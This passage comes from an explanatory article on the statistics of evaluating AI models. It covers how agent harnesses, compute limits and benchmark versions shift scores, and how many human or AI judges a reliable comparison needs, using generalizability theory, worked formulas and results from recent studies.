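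*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared three harnesses with the simple mini-swe-agent harness on 58 chains of coding requests. None of the three improved the success rate of any of the four models. GPT-5.6 did as well in one of them as in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3-Flash lost 29.3 points in another, the equivalent of 17 chains. Seven of the 12 differences were compatible with zero. GLM-5.3-Flash broke existing functions much more often in all three harnesses than in mini-swe-agent, so its losses look like a real interaction between model and harness. Each model made only one attempt per harness, so luck probably accounts for some of the other differences.

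Because of such interactions, nobody can correct a leaderboard by adding a fixed bonus or penalty for each harness. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) tested for them by comparing the gap between two harnesses across different models. On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, one harness solved 95 more problems than another with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 51 more with Claude 4 Sonnet. The interaction is the difference between those gaps, which is 44 problems, or 8.8 percentage points. In another comparison it was 15.1 points.

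Hardy and colleagues measured how well different harnesses agree in their rankings of the same models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The lower figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58. They also found that a harness could change which tasks a model solved without making it better overall. This model-by-task-by-harness effect would average out over more tasks.

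### Harnesses on Terminal-Bench

Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 used 22,198 attempts by 17 models in six harnesses. The model-by-harness interaction had a spread of 3.5 points. If that spread is a standard deviation, the interaction alone gives the gap between two models tested in one harness a standard deviation of 3.5√2, or 4.9 points. Running the 89 tasks again wouldn't reduce this variation. The interaction is one reason Messing's intervals for neighbouring models were wider than the published ones.

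*How good is your harness?* reports that on the same benchmark, choosing the best harness gains about as much as choosing the best model. This is consistent with a spread of 3.5 points, because the best and worst of six draws from a normal distribution are on average about 2.5 standard deviations apart, which is 9 points here, and general differences between harnesses would add to that. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case where changing only the harness raised a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%.

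Some apparent effects of the harness are due to time limits. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re corrected faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released version 2.1. On that version, moving an OpenAI model from the Codex harness to the Terminus 2 harness lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points. Allowing more time per task closed the gap, so the model could do the work in either harness but needed longer in Terminus 2.

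The computer that runs the test can matter too. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six levels of computing resources, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Success rates rose with extra resources, mainly because fewer attempts failed from faults such as running out of memory. A description of the harness is therefore incomplete without the time and memory limits. It should also give the benchmark version, since Terminal-Bench is now at version 4.0, and that update removed eight tasks and repaired 19.

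### Best effort or standard conditions?

An evaluator can test every model with the same prompt and harness, average over several combinations, or look for the combination that suits each model best. If all models share one harness, the harness is a fixed facet and the ranking applies only to that harness. If the evaluator averages over several, the harness is a random facet and the ranking applies to harnesses of that kind. If each model gets its best harness, the evaluator is comparing pairs of models and harnesses.

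The main argument for best effort is that common conditions can favor some models over others. Terminus 2 put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage under the original time limits, and a test that used only Codex might do the same to another company's models. A customer who plans to spend months building software around a model will also care more about what it can do in a good harness than in an average one. So will a safety team that wants to know whether a model could do something dangerous, because a poor harness could hide the ability.

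Haase and colleagues make a related argument for leaving settings such as temperature at each provider's default. The same temperature can affect two models differently, so identical settings may not make a comparison fair. The defaults are also what most users get. But using them means that the evaluation measures the provider's choices along with the model, and the provider can change those choices without changing the model.

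Best-effort scores have their own upward bias. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points too high on average. A developer that tries more prompts than its rivals gets a larger advantage, even if it isn't trying to improve its rank.

*Meta-Harness* (2026) used the same 89 Terminal-Bench tasks to search automatically for better harnesses and to compute the final score, because the researchers considered the benchmark too small and expensive to split. With Claude Haiku 4.5, their harness scored 37.6%, compared with 35.5% for the next-best reported agent, a gain of about two tasks. Some or all of that gain could disappear on new tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the harness scored 76.4%, behind another team's 81.8%, which the researchers couldn't reproduce from the published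 code.

Averaging over several conditions avoids this selection bias, but the average may include harnesses that no sensible customer would use with a particular model. GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, would score lower because of its poor results in Codex even if every customer ran it in mini-swe-agent. Hardy and colleagues recommend using several harnesses when the claim is about the model, and treating the harness as part of the system when the claim is about a product.

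That seems right for most comparisons, but best effort is better for finding out the most a model can do. If the law firm already has its own software and instructions, it should test the candidates with those. If it is willing to adapt them to the model it buys, it could allow each candidate the same number of prompts and the same amount of computing, choose each candidate's best prompt on 50 assignments, and report the score on the other 50.

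## How many human judges are needed?

If the law firm asks a second lawyer to mark the same answers, her marks may differ from the first lawyer's because she is stricter in general (the judge component) or favours a particular model (the model-by-judge component). She may also read a single answer differently, perhaps because she thinks a missing citation matters more in that case, or she may give the same answer a different mark next week. The firm's G-study can't separate different readings from inconsistency, because each lawyer marked each answer only once.

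Even experts can be very inconsistent in their own judgments. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For a borderline condition called atypia, the second diagnosis matched the first only 53% of the time. Some of the apparent disagreement between two pathologists may therefore come from each one's own inconsistency.

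The marking form can create disagreement too. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that a judge may consider two options reasonable but have to choose one. An equally careful judge may choose the other. Letting judges tick every reasonable option could reduce this kind of disagreement without adding judges.

### Physicians' marks in medical evaluations

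HealthBench tests how well models answer health questions. Physicians decide whether each answer meets a given criterion, and Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. The decisions covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Nearly all cases had decisions from exactly two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

Differences in physicians' overall strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the decisions, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to physicians reading particular cases differently and to inconsistency. But their statistical model had no term for the answer, so the 81.8% also includes real differences in quality between answers.

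By a rough calculation, disagreement about the same case accounts for about 60% of the total variance. Two physicians disagree about a case 22% of the time, and for yes-or-no decisions the variance between judges is half the disagreement rate, or 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. The 60% share is less than 81.8%, but far more than strictness alone could explain. Removing the decisions of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few bad judges don't explain the disagreement.

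Clearer questions might help more, though they would probably leave most of the disagreement in place. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. Where the uncertainty was purely medical, they disagreed on 13.4%. These categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Clinicians also disagreed in MedHELM, another medical evaluation. Their marks had an intraclass correlation, the share of variance that judges have in common, of 0.43. If that figure describes one clinician's marks, the formula used earlier for the number of tasks gives 4 × 0.57 / 0.43, or about six clinicians to mark each answer with a reliability of 0.80. Comparing two models over hundreds of answers may take far fewer marks per answer.

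### What agreement figures leave out

Percentage agreement can look high by chance. The HealthBench physicians said yes 77% of the time, and two people who said yes at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1. With agreement of 78%, it is

$$\kappa=\frac{0.78-0.646}{1-0.646}\approx 0.38$$

Kappa depends partly on how much the answers differ, so it doesn't determine how many judges an evaluation needs. In the law firm's G-study, two lawyers' marks share 0.22 of a total variance of 0.335, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0.66. If the firm chose a wider mix of easy and hard assignments, so that the task component rose from 0.06 to 0.60, the correlation would rise to 0.87. But the firm would need just as many judges to rank the models, because task difficulty cancels when all models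 do the same tasks.

Judges can even agree about something irrelevant to the comparison. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) analyses expert and crowd ratings of summaries of 100 articles by 16 systems. Differences between systems explained 18 to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, but 1% or less of the variance in the crowd's ratings of coherence and consistency, about what chance would produce. Differences between articles explained 13 to 16% of the variance in those crowd ratings, about twice the level expected by chance. The crowd workers were responding to something about the articles, but those ratings gave no detectable information about which system was better.

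Equal strictness is also weak evidence of agreement. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025) had three judges mark each model's code and output. The variance in the judges' strictness was 0.0014, compared with 2.8027 for everything else, and the paper concludes that the judges were highly consistent. The comparison shows only that they gave similar marks on average, which they could have done while disagreeing about nearly every program. Trained essay judges are also similar in strictness. In one collection of essays, pairs of judges differed on average by only 0.7 to 1.0% of the scale (*LLM Judges as Raters*, 2026).

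Low agreement between judges can be harmless. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), professional translators marked errors in machine translations. For English to Chinese, two translators' rankings of the systems on a single document had an average correlation of only 0.29. Over all the documents they shared, the correlation was 0.85, because their disagreements about particular documents mostly averaged out.

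### Many answers or many judges?

An evaluator who can pay for 1,000 ratings could get one rating for each of 1,000 answers or ten for each of 100. Riley and colleagues tested a version of this choice with 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese translation systems. Three translators had rated every system's translation of each of 181 documents. Riley and colleagues simulated many smaller studies by drawing from these ratings, then checked how often every significant difference in one study had the same direction in another.

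Rating $n$ documents once gave more stable rankings than rating $n/2$ documents twice, for both languages and at every size they tried. They didn't test more than two ratings per document. All the simulated studies drew on the same six or seven translators for each language, so the results can't show how much a completely new group of translators would change the rankings.

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves a similar result for models that answer yes-or-no questions. If judges are independent and right more often than not, and the budget is large enough, one label per question gives the best chance of finding the better of two models. A numerical search over billions of combinations suggests the same holds for small budgets.

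To see why, suppose each judge is right 80% of the time, so a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. If the judges' mistakes are unrelated to the models' mistakes, the measured gap between two models is $2q-1$ times the true gap, where $q$ is the accuracy of the labels. Majority voting therefore raises the measured gap from 60% to 79% of the true one, a factor of 1.3. But on the same budget, the evaluator can use only a third as many questions, which multiplies the standard error by about 1.7. Dorner and Hardt list some exceptions, such as when the questions are expensive or the judges' mistakes favour the worse model.

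Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) give the opposite advice in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*. They simulated ratings based on real collections of offensive or toxic comments. Model A's responses had the same distribution as people's, and model B was a distorted copy of A. For many metrics, 5 to 10 ratings per comment were too few to detect the difference between the models reliably, and as many as 100 could be best for a fixed budget. With 1,000 comments, at least 25 ratings per comment were needed to find a significant difference in mean absolute error (the average distance between a model's rating and people's average rating).

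In a follow-up, *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated judgments that fall into categories. They tried up to 500 ratings per task and found the smallest budget that could show a significant difference between the models. The table gives the best way to divide that budget for two metrics. Accuracy is how often the model matches the most common human answer, and total variation is how much the distribution of its responses differs from that of people's responses.

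| Judgments | Accuracy: ratings per task | Accuracy: tasks | Total variation: ratings per task | Total variation: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 1 | 2,500 | 120 | 8 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1 | 1,000 | 80 | 6 |
| Offensiveness, judged in 21 countries | 2 | 1,250 | 140 | 7 |
| Tweets about work, 5 categories | 1 | 250 | 40 | 6 |
| Tweets about work, 12 categories | 100 | 5 | 240 | 1 |

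Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that adding tasks helps match the majority, while adding judges helps capture the range of opinion.

The samples in the last column, such as eight comments or one tweet, are too small for choosing between two real models. They were enough in the simulation because model B was worse in much the same way on every task. Real models have different strengths, and only more tasks can average out this interaction between model and task. The simulations also gave each model as many responses per task as there were human ratings, so part of the benefit of adding judges came from extra runs of the models.

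### Average marks and average opinions

Much of the dispute disappears once we separate two uses of ratings. The first is to average the marks that judges give a model's answers. Suppose $K$ judges mark each of $N$ answers, with new judges for every answer, so that the total number of ratings is $R=NK$. Let $\sigma^2_b$ be the variance between answers and $\sigma^2_e$ the variance between judges who mark the same answer. The error variance of the average has the same form as for repeated runs, with judges in place of runs:

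$$\frac{\sigma^2_b}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_e}{NK}=\frac{K\sigma^2_b+\sigma^2_e}{R}$$

For a fixed $R$, this is lowest when $K=1$.

The second use is to compare a model's prediction with people's average opinion on each task. If the prediction is $m_i$, the true average opinion is $\mu_i$ and the average of $K$ ratings is $\bar g_i$, then the expected squared error is

$$E\left[(m_i-\bar g_i)^2\right]=(m_i-\mu_i)^2+\frac{\sigma^2_e}{K}$$

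The last term is there because a few judges give only a rough estimate of the average opinion. It doesn't depend on $N$, so adding tasks doesn't reduce it.

The table shows both uses with 600 ratings. For the average mark, 60% of ratings are positive, $\sigma^2_b$ is 0.10 and $\sigma^2_e$ is 0.14. For the comparison with opinions, 60% of people find each message offensive. For every message, one model correctly predicts 60% and the other predicts 100%.

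| Ratings per task | Tasks | Standard error of the average mark | Measured absolute error of the 60% prediction | Measured absolute error of the 100% prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 2.0 points | 48 points | 40 points |
| 3 | 200 | 2.7 points | 23 points | 40 points |
| 10 | 60 | 4.4 points | 12 points | 40 points |
| 100 | 6 | 13.0 points | 4 points | 40 points |

With one rating per message, the wrong prediction has the lower absolute error. A single judge's opinion counts as either 0% or 100%, so a prediction of 60% always misses by at least 40 points. Collecting more messages would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

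Some of the need for 100 ratings comes from the choice of metric, so adding judges is not the only solution. With squared error, the excess is the same for both models, and the correct prediction has the lower error (0.24 against 0.40) even with one rating per message.

This explanation fits another result from Pandita and colleagues. For total variation on the real collections, the narrowest confidence intervals came from designs with one to eight ratings per task, while the designs that best showed a significant difference used at least 40. Adding tasks narrows the interval, but its centre may still be far from the true value.

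The explanation also needs a qualification for tasks with many possible answers. In the collection with 12 categories, the most common category received only about 27% of the ratings, so one rating is a poor guide to the most common opinion. Even accuracy benefited from 100 ratings per tweet. Dorner and Hardt's theorem doesn't apply to this collection, because it assumes two possible answers and judges who are usually right.

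### A small pool of judges

The formulas above assume new judges for every task, but most evaluations use the same few people throughout. If $J$ judges share the work equally and each answer gets $K$ ratings, the relative error for $n_t$ tasks is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{pt}}{n_t}+\frac{\sigma^2_{pj}}{J}+\frac{\sigma^2_{ptj,e}}{n_tK}$$

Adding tasks doesn't reduce the middle term, so the firm's test with one lawyer couldn't exceed a coefficient of 0.80. When the level of the score matters, $\sigma^2_j/J$ sets a similar limit.

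It follows that one rating per answer need not mean one judge. The firm can divide the assignments among several lawyers, as long as each lawyer marks every model's answers to the assignments she receives. With the components from the firm's G-study and 200 ratings per model, the generalizability coefficients are:

| Judges | Ratings per answer | Tasks | Generalizability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 0.78 |
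| 4 | 4 | 50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 1 | 200 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 1 | 200 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 1 | 200 | 0.96 |

Four lawyers who divide 200 assignments give a more reliable result than four who all mark the same 50, for the same number of ratings, but the firm has to write 150 more assignments. In tests of people, extra tasks also take up the candidates' time. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) reports that one human judge would need at least four writing prompts of each type to reach the target reliability, while two judges would need only two. Both designs give each candidate's work four marks per type, but the one-judge design requires twice as much writing, which an AI model can do cheaply.

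Riley and colleagues confirmed that it helps to have one judge rate every system's translation of the same document. For English to German, this made the rankings roughly twice as stable as assigning translations freely. The firm should still have several lawyers mark a small sample of the same answers, because with only one rating per answer it can't tell how much of the variation comes from disagreement between lawyers.

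Most of the simulations that favoured many ratings ignored which judge gave each rating. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) took this into account in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. One of their collections has 350 chatbot conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people. In another, groups of people rated batches of 20 comments for toxicity. They repeatedly drew new sets of tasks and judges from these collections, either keeping each judge's ratings together across tasks or drawing judges separately for each task.

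When Pandita and colleagues followed the judges, the best number of ratings per task for mean absolute error rose from 40 to 100 for the conversations and from 9 to 20 for the comments. The exact figures are uncertain because they tried no number above 100 and, beyond 10, only multiples of 20. When the difference between the simulated models was smaller, the best numbers rose less, from 80 to 100 for the conversations and from 8 to 10 for the comments.

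The effect on the total number of ratings needed was clearer. Detecting a difference in accuracy on the toxic comments took 2,500 ratings instead of 500. Like assignments from the same case file, ratings from the same person aren't independent, so a hundred ratings from five people contain less information than a hundred from a hundred people.

### When disagreement is information

Disagreement between judges, treated so far as error, can be part of the answer to a question such as whether a message is offensive. If 60% of people find one message offensive and 95% find another offensive, a benchmark that records only the majority's opinion labels both simply as offensive.

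Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, suggest asking whether a correct answer exists apart from people's opinions, and whether a mistake on an obvious case is worse than one on a borderline case. For example, a tumour is either present or not, and missing it does the patient the same harm however hard it was to see. In such cases, an evaluator should use biopsies or later diagnoses if possible. Without them, a larger panel is not always more reliable, since Resnick and colleagues show that three judges together can rank two models in the wrong order when a single judge would rank them correctly.

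When no correct answer exists, or when obvious mistakes are worse than subtle ones, they recommend scoring the model against one judge at a time and averaging the scores. The average measures how well the model matches a randomly chosen person. In the earlier example, a model that always answers "offensive" matches 60% of people, the most any single answer could achieve. To test whether the model can predict how divided people are, an evaluator needs a different measure, such as the squared error of its predicted percentages.

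Defining the universe of generalization also means deciding whose opinions count. Suppose 30% of people in one country and 70% in another find a message offensive. With equal numbers of judges from each country, the combined figure is 50%, which looks like widespread uncertainty but is largely a difference between the countries. Reporting the two groups separately would show this, but hiring more judges in only one of the countries would not.

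The number of judges depends on whether the evaluator needs an accurate percentage for each message. If three out of five judges find a message offensive, Wilson's 95% interval for the share of people who would agree runs from 23% to 88%. When opinion is evenly divided, estimating that share to within 10 points takes about 96 judges per message. But if the evaluator needs only the average over 1,000 messages, one rating per message is enough to estimate it to within about 3 points, provided the ratings come from many different people.

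## How many AI judges are needed, and can they replace people?

An AI judge costs so little that the law firm could have one mark every answer a hundred times. The hundred marks would probably agree closely, but they would all come from the same model under the same marking instructions. Repeating the marking averages out only the random variation between marks. If the judge is too strict, or favors one model's writing style, the average of a hundred marks will have the same fault as a single mark.

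### Repeating one judge

Kishore demonstrates the problem with simulated data, so his figures show how the statistics behave but don't measure the quality of real judges. In his example, 120 learners of English each write to a professor to ask for more time, and three AI judges score the requests from 0 to 5. Each judge marks every request five times under each of four wordings of the marking instructions. The requests are the object of measurement, because the scores are meant to separate good requests from poor ones.

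For each combination of judge and wording, the five repeats had an agreement of 0.91 to 0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The generalizability coefficient of a single mark was only 0.74. The components that affect the ranking of the requests explain the gap:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Real differences between requests | 1.089 |
| Request-by-judge | 0.154 |
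| Request-by-wording | 0.052 |
| Request-by-judge-by-wording | 0.072 |
| Differences between repeats | 0.108 |

With one judge and one wording, the first four components are the same in every repeat, so repeat agreement counts them all as real differences between requests:

$$\frac{1.089+0.154+0.052+0.072}{1.089+0.154+0.052+0.072+0.108}=0.93$$

If the researcher wants to generalize to other judges and wordings, only the 1.089 belongs in the numerator, and the result is 0.74. Even unlimited repeats couldn't raise that figure above 0.80. Spreading the marks over judges and wordings works much better:

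| Judges | Wordings | Repeats | Marks per request | Generalizability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

If the researcher treats the three judges as fixed, the coefficient for three judges and four wordings rises from 0.93 to 0.98, but the result then applies only to how these three judges would score a request.

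Checking whether a judge's marks are consistent within a single test doesn't reliably reveal its errors. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists for which the correct verdicts were known. The judge got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong. KR-20, a common measure of internal consistency, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so it did not reveal the errors. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

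Real judges can also be stable without matching people equally well on every question. In *Can GPT replace human raters?* (Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues, 2025), three GPT models rated 687 metaphors. Their ratings were very similar across two separate sessions, as one might expect with the randomness setting at zero. The correlation with human ratings ranged from moderate to strong, depending on the property being rated and the language, and was weaker for metaphors that draw heavily on the senses or on movement. Mangiaterra and colleagues conclude that the larger models can replace or supplement human raters of metaphors. Their better evidence is that the AI ratings predicted people's response times and brain activity about as well as human ratings did.

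### How much do real judges differ?

Messing studied AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models give unsafe answers in areas such as hate speech and self-harm. Three AI judges scored 141 answers from four models. Differences in how strict the judges were overall made up 43.8% of the variance of the mean score. Judge-by-item effects, which are disagreements about particular answers, added 16.7%, and prompt-by-judge effects, where a wording makes some judges stricter than others, added 12.4%. The wording alone contributed less than 0.5%.

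Three judges are too few for a precise estimate of how much judges in general differ. The three judge-related shares total 73%, and leaving out any one judge moved that total to between 68% and 83%. No single judge therefore produced the result, but a fourth might still behave quite differently. MLCommons, which makes the AILuminate benchmark, paid Messing's salary for this work, and version 1.0 of the benchmark used several judges, the practice his analysis favours.

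Differences in judges' strictness affect the estimated share of a model's answers that are safe, but they cancel out of a ranking if the same judges score every model. Rankings depend instead on the model-by-judge interaction, which is how much some judges favor particular models more than other judges do. Messing doesn't estimate this interaction.

In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five AI models answered the questions of two benchmarks and marked one another's answers as well as their own. The benchmarks were MT-Bench, a set of 80 general questions with follow-ups, and MindEval, which simulates 50 mental-health conversations. The judges differed greatly in strictness on both. On MindEval's five-point scale, for example, Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 3.38 from one judge and 1.69 from another, yet four of the five judges ranked the models in exactly the same order. But on MT-Bench,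 three different models came first, depending on the judge.

Qwen ranked itself joint first on MT-Bench, although the panel as a whole ranked it last. Zhu and colleagues consider this consistent with a preference for its own work. But Qwen gave all five models between 7.87 and 8.02 out of 10, so it may have been unable to tell them apart. On MindEval, it ranked itself last.

Using several judges need not cost more than using one. Zhu and colleagues propose having the judges take turns, as several lawyers could divide a set of assignments between them. They simulated small versions of MT-Bench with five marks per question for each model and checked how often the top model differed from the full panel's choice:

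| Who gives the five marks | Top model differs from the panel's |
|---|---|
| One judge, for five answers | 51% |
| A random judge for each of five answers | 33% |
| All five judges, for the same answer | 27% |
| Each judge in turn, for five different answers | 20% |

Having the judges take turns evens out differences in their strictness and averages over five answers. However, the test compares each method with the opinion of the same five judges, so it can't detect a preference that all five share.

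### Are AI judges as reliable as people?

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* compared human and AI judges of student writing. Thirty students of Mandarin at American colleges each wrote two stories and two email replies, and two trained human judges and seven AI judges marked all 120 essays. For a test with two tasks of each type and two judges, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 with human judges and 0.71 with AI judges. Two AI judges marking the same task agreed less than two human judges did about which students were better. The AI marks were also less dependable for emails alone (0.51) than for stories alone (0.65), largely because a student's marks varied more from one email to the other.

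The sample is small, and the estimate for people comes from only two judges. The seven AI judges were a mix of older models, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the coefficient applies to judges drawn at random from such a group. Current models, or a careful selection from the seven, might do better.

A panel of one person and two AI judges was more reliable than a panel of three AI judges. On the emails, however, one person and one AI judge were more reliable than one person and two AI judges. Adding the second AI judge reduced the person's share of the average from a half to a third, which lowered reliability more than the extra marks raised it. Giving the human marks more weight could avoid this problem.

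Averaging over a panel of AI judges can improve agreement with people. Messing compared AI judgments with human votes on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. When the judges rated each answer from 1 to 5, a single judge agreed with the voter 67.0% of the time, excluding ties. The average over three judges and five wordings agreed 72.5% of the time. When the judges chose directly between the two answers, averaging raised agreement only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

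Some of the gain came from the wordings, so it doesn't measure the value of extra judges alone. The remaining disagreements don't all count as mistakes by the panel, because each match has one person's vote and another person might have voted the other way.

### What more judges can't repair

Suppose every AI judge gives somewhat higher marks to longer answers. Let judge $j$ add $\bar b + d_j$ points for each unit of extra length, where $\bar b$ is the average preference among all judges and $d_j$ is that judge's departure from it. A model whose answers are $L$ units longer than average then gains

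$$L\bar b+\frac{L}{n_j}\sum_{j=1}^{n_j} d_j$$

The second term is part of the model-by-judge interaction, and it shrinks as the number of judges $n_j$ grows. The first term doesn't change with $n_j$, and because all the judges share it, a G-study counts it as a real difference between models.

Kishore built a preference for longer answers into his simulated AI judges. They gave 0.23 points more than people did for each standard deviation of length, which was 9.5 words. The averaged AI score still correlated at 0.88 with the average human score and had almost the same mean. The extra variance from length also made the AI scores look more reliable. If the law firm's judges had this preference, a model whose answers were one standard deviation longer than a rival's would gain 0.23 points on it. That exceeds the 0.20 points the firm could detect with 50 tasks and four judges, so length alone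 could give the model a statistically significant lead.

Evidence on whether real AI judges prefer longer answers is mixed. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that the longer of two summaries won about 74% of the time with four AI judges, but the longer summaries may also have been better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality by padding some answers and truncating others. Three of its five judges favoured padded answers, while Claude slightly preferred unpadded ones. These four judges usually recognized that a truncated answer was worse. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length preference in 21 judges on MT-Bench, but warns against assuming the same for other tasks. Evaluators therefore have to test for length bias with their own judges and task.

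Judges can also share mistakes about particular answers. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel contains about as much information as this many independent judges:

$$k_{\text{effective}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

This is the design effect again, with judges in place of related tasks.

| Judges | $\rho=0.21$ | $\rho=0.39$ | $\rho=0.56$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
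| 5 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 4.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The first and last correlations come from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, and 0.56 among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Those last three were right 91 to 93% of the time, but they often made the same mistakes. Choosing leading judges from different companies didn't help much, since they shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did.

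The middle value is from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel on one dataset and better on two others, but finding the best judge requires correct answers to check against. Kohli estimates that human panels were about twice as independent as the AI panel. This comparison may be biased in people's favor, because the "correct" answer was the majority opinion of 100 people, so any systematic difference between AI judges and people counts as a shared AI error.

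A more independent panel of judges isn't always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% for a panel of only GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

Mistakes that judges share do less harm to a comparison of models if they are unrelated to which model wrote the answer, because they average out over more tasks. The evaluator must then calculate the error from the tasks, not the votes. In up to 28% of cases simulated by Hossain and colleagues, counting ten judges' votes on each task as ten independent observations produced a significant result that disappeared in the correct analysis. A shared preference for one model's style is worse, because neither more judges nor more tasks will remove it.

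### Checking AI judges against people

To find a shared preference, the evaluator needs marks from outside the panel. The law firm could have its lawyers mark a random sample of the answers and compare their decisions with the AI judge's. For accept-or-reject decisions, let $f$ be the share of bad answers that the AI judge accepts and $m$ the share of good answers that it rejects. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of all answers, the share that is really good is

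$$\frac{a-f}{1-f-m}$$

Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of the checklist points it should have rejected and rejected 0.1% of those it should have accepted. If a judge with these error rates had accepted 71 of the firm's 100 answers, the corrected figure would be about 68%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct for this bias, calculate confidence intervals, and divide the human-marked sample between good and bad answers. The division matters because a random sample of 100 would contain only about 32 bad answers, and an estimate of $f$ from so few would have a standard error of about 5 points.

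The firm also needs these error rates separately for each model. If the judge wrongly accepts 20% of bad answers from a model that writes at length, 71 acceptances mean that about 64% of its answers are good, instead of 68%. A single correction for both models would hide the bias that affects their ranking.

Human marks can also show which parts of the marking scheme need fixing. In Zhu's study, 25 of the judge's 85 errors came from five of the 130 checklist points, so rewriting those five might have been more useful than adding a second judge.

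Regression can test for a suspected bias in the AI judges, such as a preference for long answers. For each answer in the human-marked sample, the evaluator subtracts the average human mark from the AI mark and checks whether the difference grows with length. In Kishore's data, this recovered the built-in effect of 0.23 points, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.32. The method can give a false alarm if the AI judges use more of the scale than people do, because the difference will then grow with anything correlated with quality. Kishore suggests including the human mark in the regression to guard against this. If the effect is real, the evaluator can tell the judges to ignore length, calibrate their scores against the human ones or adjust for length in the analysis, and then repeat the check. A regression finds only the preferences that someone thought to test, and it can't detect a preference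 for long answers that the lawyers share.

### When can an AI judge take a person's place?

People disagree with one another, so an AI judge can be as useful as one of them without matching them perfectly. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this idea into a statistical test. At least three people and the AI judge mark the same 50 to 100 examples. The evaluator then leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the AI judge or that person came closer to the others' marks on each example.

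Let $\rho^f$ be the share of examples on which the AI judge did at least as well as the person, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the person did at least as well as the AI judge. Ties count in both. The AI judge beats that person if the data show, with statistical significance, that

$$\rho^f>\rho^h-\varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of AI marks, so the AI judge can beat a person while being slightly worse. It passes if it beats at least half of the people after a correction for multiple comparisons. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six older models passed with some prompt.

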